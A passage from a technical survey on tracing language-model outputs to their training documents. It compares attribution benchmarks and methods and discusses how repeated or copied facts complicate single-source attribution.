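The last step measures support, because it counts documents that state the fact. Those documents must also have influenced the answer as a group, since the model had no other way to learn the fact, but any one of them may have made no difference.

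### Crossing facts with wording

New wording in the question doesn't make the test hard by itself. Suppose the training data contain Document A, which states the Harrow fact in different words, and otherwise only unrelated text. A method that mostly responds to phrasing could still put A first, because nothing else resembles the question. A good test needs four kinds of document:

| | Same wording as the model's sentence | Different wording |
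|---|---|---|
| **Same fact** | "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." | Document A: "Cars first drove over the new crossing at Harrow in 1932." |
| **Different fact** | Document B: "The Selwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1957." | "Lorries have crossed the river at Selwick since 1957." |

Suppose a method gives scores of 4 and 1 to the top row and 3 and 0 to the bottom row. Sharing the fact raises the average score by 1 point, from 1.5 to 2.5, while sharing the wording raises it by 3 points, from 0.5 to 3.5. A test with only the right-hand column would not show the effect of wording, because it would only compare A, which scores 1, with the lorry example, which scores 0. The decisive comparison is between A, which shares only the fact, and B, which shares only the wording, and the method ranks B first.

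A harder version of Document B ends in the right answer: "The Selwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." If the measurement function f covers only the year, training on the original B probably makes 1932 less likely after these words, but training on the harder version makes it more likely. The harder version doesn't support the Harrow date, but it may influence the model's answer. Whether a method is wrong to rank it highly depends on whether the user wants to find documents that support the answer or documents that influence it.

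### Real facts and swapped names

Early benchmarks used real facts. FTRACE, which Akyürek and colleagues released in 2022, pairs facts with the encyclopedia sentences that state them. The researchers fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on facts it did not already know, then searched for the training sentences it had learned them from. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that BM25, which matches words, did better than embedding search and TracIn, a gradient method that adds up a document's scores at several stages of training. But a sentence that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question, which gave BM25 a large advantage.

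*DATE-LM* tries to remove this advantage by taking real facts with a particular answer, such as Microsoft, and replacing it in half of the training examples with a related one, such as Google. A model that then answers "Google" to a held-out question whose correct answer is Microsoft probably learned this from the altered examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the questions after this training, compared with 1.9% without it.

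BM25 did worse than gradient methods on this benchmark. Its recall@50 was between 0.24 and 0.31 on three models, while the cosine similarity of gradients scored between 0.49 and 0.63. However, on the largest model, comparing internal representations did as well as comparing gradients.

The introduction to *DATE-LM* describes the swap as a kind of paraphrasing, but it changes only one name in the sentence. This removes a clue that word matching can use, but doesn't test whether a method can identify the same fact in different words. The questions also come from examples held out of training, so a correct result seems to be any example with the same swap rather than a statement of one particular fact. There are about 60 such examples on average.

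### CATT: from one document per fact to fifty

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) comes much closer to the four-way comparison. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced it in October 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts and changed one property of the training data at a time.

In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 whatever number it receives, and both names are tokens new to the model. Another language model wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function in seven styles, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a mathematical treatment. The test question for f7 is "The output of f7(67) is". None of the documents contains the phrase "the output of" or uses the number in the question as an input.

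The lexical distractors copy the question's format but name a different function, as in "The output of g7(45) is v7". Like the harder version of Document B, they end in the right answer. There is one distractor for every document that states a fact.

The main experiments used 50 facts with 1 to 50 documents each. With five or more documents per fact and no distractors, the model answered every test question correctly, so it had learned the facts in a form that carried over to new wording. The table shows recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N:

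| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 1 document, with distractors | 10 documents, with distractors | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

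The recall of TRAK, a gradient method that compresses each gradient to a short list of numbers, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact increased. Compression explains part of this drop, since recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 with 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000. The recall of EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, also declined, though less steadily. Adding distractors brought recall close to zero for both methods.

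BM25 still performed well because the names were invented. The token f7 appears only in the question and in the documents about f7, so it works almost like a label on the source. BM25 also ranked the documents in a few seconds, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on one GPU.

The second task uses ordinary words. Each fact is a rule for sorting objects, for instance that a piece of luggage goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and otherwise to the Cedar queue. The question describes a new object with a new combination of properties, such as a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap. The model needed several documents to learn each rule, and its accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty. Gradient methods did poorly even without distractors. The best of them, EK-FAC, had an average recall of 0.19.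 BM25 again found every document, this time because the question and the documents used the same words for the properties.

### Why the gradient methods missed the documents

The researchers trace much of the failure to the factor 1 − p, which gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. The model had nearly memorised the planted documents. In the experiments with distractors, it gave tokens in the planted documents an average probability above 0.99, compared with roughly 0.8 for those in the distractors. The tokens that state the fact therefore had almost no weight.

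The first change replaces the training document's loss with the negative log-odds, which cancels this factor. It changes ∇L(z), the document's part of the influence formula, but not f. The second change scores a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of by all its tokens.

Averaged over all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. In one sorting example, using the log-odds alone moved a correct document from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. The ordinary loss had given the highest scores to the names of objects, while the log-odds gave higher scores to the words for the outcome.

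This doesn't mean that the methods had failed only because of the factor 1 − p, or that the distractors had beaten them only through shared wording. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document stating a fact has around 250, so the distractors were also much shorter. The next table separates these effects for the function task with distractors. It gives the average recall for different ways of combining the token scores:

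| Document score | Dot product, ordinary loss | Dot product, log-odds | EK-FAC, ordinary loss | EK-FAC, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Sum of all tokens | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Average of the top ten | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With the log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raises the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85. Averaging divides a document's score by its length, so one relevant token in a 12-token distractor counts about twenty times as much as one in a planted document. Grosse and colleagues used the sum, which avoids this problem. Much of the distractors' effect therefore came from their short length. A fairer test of wording would use distractors as long as the real sources.

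The log-odds change also lacks the usual justification for an influence score. The influence formula predicts the effect of removing a document from training, and the model was trained on the ordinary loss, so the document's gradient should come from that loss. One possible reason the change helps is that the model initially gave the planted tokens low probabilities. The factor 1 − p was therefore close to 1 when the model learned them, and dropping it may describe the training run better than using its value at the end.

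If so, the benefit should be smaller for documents that a model sees only once in pretraining and does not memorise. In CATT's training, by contrast, the model saw the same documents between 4 and 200 times, depending on how many there were, and lost some of its general ability. With ten documents per fact, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.5% to 31.5%, or to 19.7% with distractors.

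Even with both changes, TrackStar's recall was only 0.13 with distractors, perhaps because it still gave extra weight to short documents. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC still reached only 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25.

### Retraining without the top documents

CATT counts documents that state the fact, so its recall figures don't measure whether the top documents caused the answer. The researchers tested for causation on FTRACE by removing documents and retraining. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of mT5 on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. The labels identify 11,522 training examples that state these facts. The researchers used each method to select the same number of examples to remove.

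A retrained model with nothing removed answered about 86% of the 50 questions correctly. The table shows how far accuracy fell below that level, and what happened to other facts about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces:

| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
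|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the 50 facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's top results | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, original | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 | 7.7 |

Using the log-odds improved every gradient method, which is good evidence that the benefit isn't limited to one benchmark. Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference here.

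Surprisingly, removing every labelled statement of the facts (first row) lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by up to 46, even though most of those examples did not carry the label. Some unlabelled sentences may also state the facts, a problem that invented facts avoid. The model may also have worked out many of the answers from related examples. The researchers found that the top results included examples that teach the usual answers for a relation. The last column also supports this explanation, since removing EK-FAC's selections lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 13.9 points.

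On real facts, the documents that a recall test counts as correct can be less influential than others. With invented facts, removing every statement of a fact from the training data should leave the model guessing, so support and influence should agree much better. This makes the results clearer, but a method that does well on planted facts can still return mostly indirect evidence for real ones.

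### FakeWiki: articles that look right but lack the answer

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used longer documents in ordinary language. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places, events and ideas, a collection they call FakeWiki. For each article they prepared five short questions and three further kinds of document:

- *Paraphrases* state the same facts in different words.
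- *Camouflaged versions* hide the answers in an article on an unrelated subject, for instance in a footnote or a picture caption.
- *Look-alikes* keep the article's subject and most of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answers.

They trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on all of this text but not on the questions.

The look-alikes test something that CATT's distractors don't. A look-alike for the Harrow article would be about the Harrow Bridge but leave out the year it opened. Averaging over paraphrases can't filter out such a page.

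Li and colleagues compared eleven existing search methods with two of their own, SteerFuse and ScoringModel. SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison inside the model. For the comparison, it adds up the directions that the output step uses for the answer's tokens and compares the sum with each document's average activation. ScoringModel is a small network trained on responses with known sources to match each response with its source and reject other documents, including similar ones. The researchers trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

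They also varied the wording of the questions. The table gives recall@10 in percent, averaged over the nine models:

| Question | Best of the eleven existing methods | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced, with a key to the replacements | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
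| Indirect or requiring several steps | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| **Average** | **37.3** | **42.3** | **52.2** |

The wording of the question matters a great deal, even though the source stays the same. The question can also matter more to the search than the answer does. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding method found the source for 3.7% of the plain questions when it searched with the answer alone and 28.9% with both. An answer of a few words may not name its subject, which helps explain the difference.

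The rise from 37.3 to 42.3 is weak evidence for measuring internal representations. SteerFuse was only 2.0 points better on average than the stronger of its two parts, and the text search provided almost all of the benefit from combining them. SteerFuse's representation of the answer also comes from the exact tokens, so it doesn't measure meaning. The comparison inside the model helped most when the researchers replaced words in the question, adding about 7.5 points.

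ScoringModel's improvement is larger, but it may depend more on the question than on the model that answered it. Its recall on plain questions was between 76.5% and 78.2% for all nine models, even though they differ greatly in size and ability. Training ScoringModel also requires thousands of responses with known sources, which nobody has for ordinary pretraining data.

All of these methods look for documents that support the response. Li and colleagues included no gradient methods and did not retrain any model without the documents a method found. They warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the response but does not prove that the document caused the response.

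The benchmark also has gaps as a test of support. A search counts as successful if any valid version of the article is in the top ten, so a method can score well without ever finding a camouflaged version, and the figures don't show how well it recognises a fact in a completely different setting. The only word-matching method in the comparison was MinHash, which scored below 1%. MinHash estimates how much of two texts' combined wording appears in both, which is almost none for a five-word answer and a 500-word article. The eleven methods did not include BM25, which did so well on CATT. Many of the questions probably name the article's invented subject, which would give BM25 an advantage here too.

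### Removing real facts and grammar

Another way to control the data is to remove existing text instead of adding invented text. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in November 2026 with models they trained from scratch, so the results concern pretraining rather than a short round of fine-tuning. They tested facts and four points of grammar, and kept only the questions that the model trained on all the text got right and the model trained without the relevant sentences got wrong.

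This check showed how difficult it is to isolate a real fact. Of the 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had at least ten relevant sentences, the full model recalled 20.5%. Removing those sentences lowered the figure by only 3.2 points, and some facts became easier to recall. For example, removing "Warsaw" from the data eliminated a competing answer to "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Just 261 facts met the condition that only the full model recalled them.

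Removing sentences had a much larger effect on grammar. Accuracy on negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, fell from 86% to 54% in the largest model.

Using the ranking that subtracts a sentence's influence on an incorrect version, the researchers counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction or both halves of the fact. The best method for each kind of query reached these figures:

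| What the model learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" and "all" | 86% |
| Word order in questions with "which" | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore", "ever") | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

The grammar results also show that the methods depended heavily on particular words. For the polarity items, only about 30% of the relevant sentences in the top ten used a different item from the one in the query, such as "ever" for a query with "at all". For reflexive pronouns and questions with "which", the share was below 3%. The methods therefore mostly found sentences containing the same word as the query. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model may learn "himself" mainly from sentences that contain it.

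BM25 did worse on facts than the gradient methods, the opposite of its result on CATT. Much of this comes from comparing each fact with a wrong answer. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels everything except the two countries, so BM25 ranks any sentence about France highly. It did much better when the researchers used only the correct statement. It was also right every time on reflexive pronouns, where the two versions differ only in the pronoun.

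This study doesn't vary wording and content separately. A sentence that mentions both Paris and France counts as correct even if it doesn't say Paris is the capital, and regardless of how close its phrasing is to the query's. All the influence scores also depend on the probability of one exact sentence.

### Comparing the measurements directly

None of these four studies compares the paraphrase-averaged, meaning-class and concept measurements. CATT would be a good starting point, but its answers are single tokens. An answer such as "v7" has no paraphrases, and its meaning class has hardly any other members. The question could still be reworded, but the answer that f measures would stay the same.

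A benchmark for this purpose would require whole sentences. It would include all four kinds of document from the table about Harrow and Selwick, at similar lengths, and use the same estimator each time so that only f changed. It would also need names that don't identify the source by themselves. In CATT, with five documents for each of 50 facts, a function's name appears in 5 of 250 documents, and BM25 gives it a weight of about log(50) = 3.9. If an invented bridge had a name that also appeared in 95 documents about other things, the weight would be only log(2.5) = 0.9, and word matching would have to rely on the rest of the sentence.

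Planted facts also make it possible to test a measurement function without any attribution method. Researchers could train one set of models on all the data, a second without the documents like A, and a third without the documents like B, then compute f in each. With invented numbers, the average results might be:

| Training data | Probability of the original sentence | Probability of any answer with the same meaning |
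|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Without documents like A | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Without documents like B | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In this example, the string measurement depends on both kinds of document, while the meaning-class probability depends only on those that state the fact.

A few training runs would be enough to detect the large effect of removing the facts. Showing that removing documents like B has no effect would take many more runs, because results vary between them.

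The concept measurement would be the hardest to include because the researchers would have to fine-tune every model from the same starting point or find the direction again in each one.

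## Whether an idea repeated across the training data has a single source

A planted fact has a few known sources, but most facts appear many times on the web. Even in a small experiment, the CATT benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, recall fell as more documents stated each fact. Better estimators could fix only part of this problem. If several documents are each enough to teach a fact, removing any one changes little, even though removing all of them removes the fact.

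### Five documents that state one fact

Suppose five documents state that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932. A model trained on k of them gives the right year with probability

**P(k) = 1 − 0.5^k**

Each document halves the remaining chance of a wrong answer, so the probability rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and finally 0.969. How much did one of the five contribute? The answer depends on the question:

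| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far would the probability fall without this document? | P(5) − P(4) | 0.031 |
| How far would it fall without all five? | P(5) − P(0) | 0.969 |
| How high would it be with only this document? | P(1) | 0.5 |
| What is this document's equal share of the total? | 0.969 / 5 | 0.194 |

The effects of removing each of the five documents individually add up to 0.156, so more than four fifths of the total effect isn't credited to any document. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains the shortfall by dividing an example's contribution into unique and shared information. Removing the example takes away only the unique information, because other examples still supply the shared information.

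The equal share is the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues define it as a weighted average of what a document adds to every possible subset of the others, which is the same as averaging over every order in which the documents could be added. A Harrow document adds 0.5 if it comes first, and 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 or 0.031 if it comes second, third, fourth or fifth. All five positions are equally likely, so the average is 0.194. The same result follows from two of the rules that define the Shapley value, which are that documents with the same effect get the same score and that the scores add up to the total.

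But a real training run has only one order, so the running total that Wang and colleagues keep during training would give the first document 0.5 and the last 0.031. Their more exact version divides credit among similar texts, but only within the same batch, the group of texts that the model processes in one step. Copies in different batches still get unequal credit because they came up at different times in training.

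### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough. The standard legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. In a simple version of the Harrow case, any one of the five documents is enough to make the model answer correctly.

In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links them. The model would still answer correctly if any one of the five documents were removed, so no single document counts as a cause, although the five together do. Lewis thought people's intuitions about such symmetrical cases were too unsettled to decide between theories. In 1986 he extended his account to chance events, requiring the effect to be much less probable without the cause. With the original probabilities, removing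 one document would lower the chance of a correct answer only from 0.969 to 0.938, which would hardly qualify.

Lawyers need a different test, since a simple "but for" test would excuse both people who lit the fires. Under Richard Wright's NESS test, which builds on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, something is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Any one of the five Harrow documents, together with the model's training on everything else, is sufficient for the right answer, and without that document the set would not be sufficient. Each of the five documents is therefore a cause.

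Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same verdict by testing for dependence under changed conditions. If the other four documents were missing, the result would depend on the fifth, so the fifth counts as a cause. Halpern's later revision lets the test hold other things fixed only as they actually were, so the cause is the set of five and each document is only part of it. Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of changes that would make the document decisive. Here the other four documents would have to be removed, so each document has a responsibility of 1/5, close to the Shapley share of 0.194.

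These theories differ over what counts as a cause, not over what would happen if someone retrained the model. A report that a document "was not a source" may therefore reflect only the choice of test.

Training also produces *preemption*, in which one cause brings about an effect before another cause can. For example, the model learned the Harrow date from the local history before the guidebook repeated it late in training. Removing the local history wouldn't show that it was the source, since the model would then have learned the date from the guidebook.

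### Scoring documents as a group

Removing documents together avoids much of the problem. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the leave-group-out effect of a set S as the value of f after retraining without S, minus its value for the original model. The usual shortcut adds up the influence of each member. Heo and colleagues keep that sum and add a correction:

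**effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) · u_Sᵀ · H_f · u_S**

Here f is a quantity to minimise, such as a loss, and N is the number of training documents. Each document has a vector u = H⁻¹·∇L, and u_S is the sum of these vectors over the group. H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Expanding the last term gives one entry for each pair of documents. This entry is usually positive when the two documents would move the model in similar directions, so a plain sum underestimates the effect of removing similar documents.

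The Harrow example gives a sense of how far the correction can go. Let f be the chance of a wrong answer, and suppose that each document moves a single parameter by the same amount:

| Documents removed | True rise in the chance of error | Sum of single influences | Sum with the pair correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.065 | 0.133 |
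| 4 | 0.469 | 0.087 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.108 | 0.296 |

The correction works well for removing one or two documents but misses most of the effect of removing all five, because the true effect more than doubles with each further removal and a formula built from pairs can't capture that growth. It would do even worse for a fact with fifty copies.

In six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores predicted the results of retraining substantially better than plain sums did. Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, and it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Neither experiment traced a fact to its sources.

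Sums err in the other direction, overestimating the combined effect, when the starting point is a model trained on none of the documents. The first Harrow document adds 0.5 to the probability, and five times that is 2.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole sets of documents from both starting points. *Information loss* is how much uncertainty about a prediction increases when the set is left out of training. *Information gain* is how much that uncertainty falls when a model is trained on the set alone.

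They prove that the two scores are nearly equal when each example is weak evidence. For instance, if each Harrow document removed only 1% of the remaining chance of error, the first would add 0.01 and the fifth 0.0096. The scores differ much more for strong evidence, such as a plain statement of the fact, where the first document adds 0.5 and the fifth 0.031.

Tailor and colleagues build a set one example at a time, each time choosing the one that adds most to those already chosen, so a second copy of the same page ranks lower. This helps someone who wants varied sources, but it hides how many copies there were. The score for a single example also has no sign, so a page that makes the model more likely to output 1934 could rank as highly as one that makes it more likely to output 1932.

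### Sufficient and necessary sets

Another approach is to look for the smallest sets of documents that determine whether the model's probability of giving the right year reaches a chosen threshold t. A *minimal sufficient set* is a group of documents that brings the probability to at least t without the others, but would not if it lost any member. A *minimal necessary set* is a group whose removal takes the probability below t, where removing only part of the group would not.

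| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any one document (5 sets) | All five (1 set) |
| 0.8 | Any three (10 sets) | Any three (10 sets) |
| 0.9 | Any four (5 sets) | Any two (10 sets) |
| 0.95 | All five (1 set) | Any one document (5 sets) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 changes each document from sufficient but not necessary to necessary but not sufficient, even though the documents and the model stay the same. Most rows also contain several equally good sets, so a program that returns only one has chosen it arbitrarily.

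In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) searched for the smallest sets of training points whose removal would change a text classifier's prediction. Classification provides a natural threshold because the predicted category either changes or stays the same. They often found small sets for simple models, using approximations based on influence functions, and suggest using the size of the set as a measure of robustness. For a repeated idea, that size is more informative than which documents the set contains.

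*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), which deals with the features of an input, defines necessity more strictly. It counts a set as necessary only if removing it lowers the prediction to about its baseline level. Under this definition, with a tolerance of 0.05, any four of the five Harrow documents are sufficient, but only all five together are necessary.

### How often a single removal misses the dependence

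Retraining a language model for every set of documents would take too much computation, but hiding parts of an input takes seconds. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the second method to study facts repeated in long documents with charts and tables. A report might show a number in a chart on page 7 and repeat it in a sentence on page 34. In one of the paper's samples, 19.5% of questions had a second, equally good statement of a required fact outside the place the benchmark had marked as the source.

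The researchers gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the fact. They first hid the marked source, then every copy that they had found. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Marked source hidden | Every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
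| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the first test but failed the second. Testing only one region would wrongly suggest that these answers didn't depend on the fact in the document. For facts without a known copy, only 11–33% of answers survived when the marked source was hidden.

Yuan and colleagues point out that even hiding every copy can't show which one the model read. They also tried ContextCite, which hides random parts of the input and estimates how much each part contributes. When a fact had copies, the marked source got about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together got about as much as a single source usually does. The Shapley value shares credit in a similar way.

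The figures come from only 25 to 32 items per model, which the researchers selected because they contained copies. More importantly, the researchers masked parts of an input rather than training data. A model can attend to a second copy in its input, whereas a second training document affects it only through the parameters. The reasoning about removing one of several copies also applies to training data, but the percentages may not.

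The study also found that choosing test questions by masking can exclude repeated facts. One benchmark built this way kept 68% of the questions without a copy and 37% of those with one. A training-data benchmark that kept only facts sensitive to the removal of one document would presumably also exclude more of the repeated facts, so its results would be of little use for understanding common ideas.

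### More documents bear on a meaning than on a phrase

Redundancy is a bigger problem when attribution measures content instead of exact wording. Suppose ten documents state that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, and one of them calls it "the iron shortcut to market". If the model repeats that phrase, the source of the string is clear, because removing that document could make the exact string very unlikely. But the other nine still state the date, so under the same formula the probability that the model states it falls by only 0.5^10, or about 0.001, which is too little to identify one document as the source of the fact.

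The documents that state a particular claim in any words include all those that state it in one particular wording, and usually many more. Distinctive wording is therefore usually found in fewer documents than the claim it expresses, but a stock phrase such as "opened to traffic in" may occur in far more documents than the date that follows it.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, show how widely the relevant text can be spread. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on different versions of a Persian web collection. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones:

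| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full collection | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

Removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing all mentions of the fact's subject lowered it by 14.2. A control that removed text at random shows that these drops were not caused by losing text in general. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also connects names that occur in neighbouring sentences.

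Some of the remaining knowledge seems to have come from English. When all Persian mentions of the subject were removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of the facts it got wrong in English. Before any Persian training, the two figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. English pages can therefore be among the sources of a Persian answer, even though the languages have different scripts. The effect was limited, and almost absent for subjects that rarely appeared in the English data. Models that share more between languages would have even more possible sources for an answer.

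### Ideas that no document states

The opposite happens when a model combines several documents to form an idea. In the earlier example, one document said that the Harrow Bridge opened in the same year as the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and another gave the Sydney date as 1932. Suppose the model gives the right Harrow date with probability 0.8 if it was trained on both documents, and never otherwise. Removing either document lowers this probability by 0.8, so the effects of the single removals add up to 1.6, twice the total effect. When documents repeat the same idea, these effects add up to less than the total. The Shapley value here is 0.4 for each document.

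In practice, the two situations occur together. Thousands of pages give the Sydney date, while perhaps only one compares it with Harrow. A removal test would give nearly all the credit to the comparison and almost none to any page about Sydney. A reader may want this result, since the comparison is the unusual part, but it does not mean the Sydney date was unimportant.

It is hard to show that a real model assembled a fact in this way. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early points in the training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They chose facts that each model had just learned, replaced some of the documents it had been trained on immediately beforehand, and repeated that part of the training. Replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to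 66.5 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve.

Chains of facts across documents are one possible explanation, and Nadkarni and colleagues give two simpler ones. The models may have been trained on relevant documents earlier, or may have learned from documents about similar names. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the models from learning the facts, but it meant changing between 17% and 44% of the data, so the result does little to identify a source.

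Studies of grammar disagree on whether models can generalise from indirect examples. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues (2024) instead added made-up words in indirect examples and found that models did not generalise from them. Sindlinger and colleagues also acknowledge that their own method of removing all the relevant text is limited, because if a property emerges from combining many examples, no set of documents that a filter could remove fully contains it.

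A source is a document that both influenced the output and contains the idea. When an idea is assembled from parts found in different documents, this definition has to be applied to each part. Each document can be the source of its part, but the combination may have no source in the training data and may even be new.

### Documents that copied one another

Now suppose that a newspaper reported the Harrow opening in 1932 and the other four documents copied the date from it. Removing the newspaper report from the training data lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.031, as before. But if nobody had written the report, the copies would not exist either, and the probability would fall by 0.969. Attribution methods estimate only the first effect, because they change the training data but not the events that produced it.

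The influence scores would not identify the original. If the five texts are nearly identical, so are their gradients. The Shapley value gives them equal scores by design, so copying also reduces the newspaper's share from the 0.5 it would have as the only document to 0.194. A mistake copied from one text to the next would be better evidence of where the idea originated.

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, find a similar effect in a mathematical model of creative work. They propose, as a new criterion rather than a description of current law, that an output infringes on an existing work if the system could not have produced it without that work in its training data. In the model, each work is a point in a space of possible works, and a generator is a rule that determines which new points a system can produce from a collection of works. Adding works to the collection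 never reduces what the generator can produce, and feeding its own output back in adds nothing.

A simple generator can produce anything that lies between existing works. Suppose there are eleven works on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Removing the work at 4 changes nothing, because there are still works on either side of it. Without the work at 0, the generator can't produce anything below 1, and without the work at 10, it can't produce anything above 9. Outputs between 1 and 9, or 80% of the range, depend on no single work.

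Liang and Lu prove that if someone adds a dependent output to the collection, the set of outputs that depend on no single work grows. The derivative work gives a second way to produce some outputs that previously required the original, so those outputs no longer depend on the original. By this criterion, the correct Harrow answer would depend on the newspaper before the copies appeared but not afterwards. The dependence returns if the original and derivative authors make a joint claim, because the test then removes all their works together. An output can therefore depend on a group of works without depending on any single work in it.

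How often very unusual works appear determines whether outputs become less dependent on any single work as the collection grows. If extreme works are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), the share of outputs that depend on no single work approaches 100%. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), many outputs can still depend on one extreme work, however large the collection.

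Two distributions on a line illustrate the difference. If the works' distances from zero follow an exponential distribution, which has light tails, the average gap between the two outermost works is about 13% of the average maximum distance with a thousand works. With a million it is still about 7%, so dependence can fade quite slowly. If the distances follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which has heavy tails, the outermost work has a 50% chance of being more than twice as far out as the next, regardless of the number of works.

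It is unclear which case real writing resembles. Liang and Lu cite evidence that revenue, citations and attention have heavy tails, but successful works aren't necessarily unusual. Their criterion also treats production as either possible or impossible, whereas a language model assigns some probability to almost any sentence. Applying the criterion to a model would require a probability threshold, and the table of sufficient and necessary sets shows how much the choice of threshold can matter.

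### Undefined or only graded

A common idea may have no single source, or it may have many sources that each contributed a little. The formula P(k) = 1 − 0.5^k fits two different accounts of learning.

On the first account, the model learns the fact gradually. Each of the five documents raises the model's probability for the fact halfway from its current value to 1, so all five contributed and no single document is the source.

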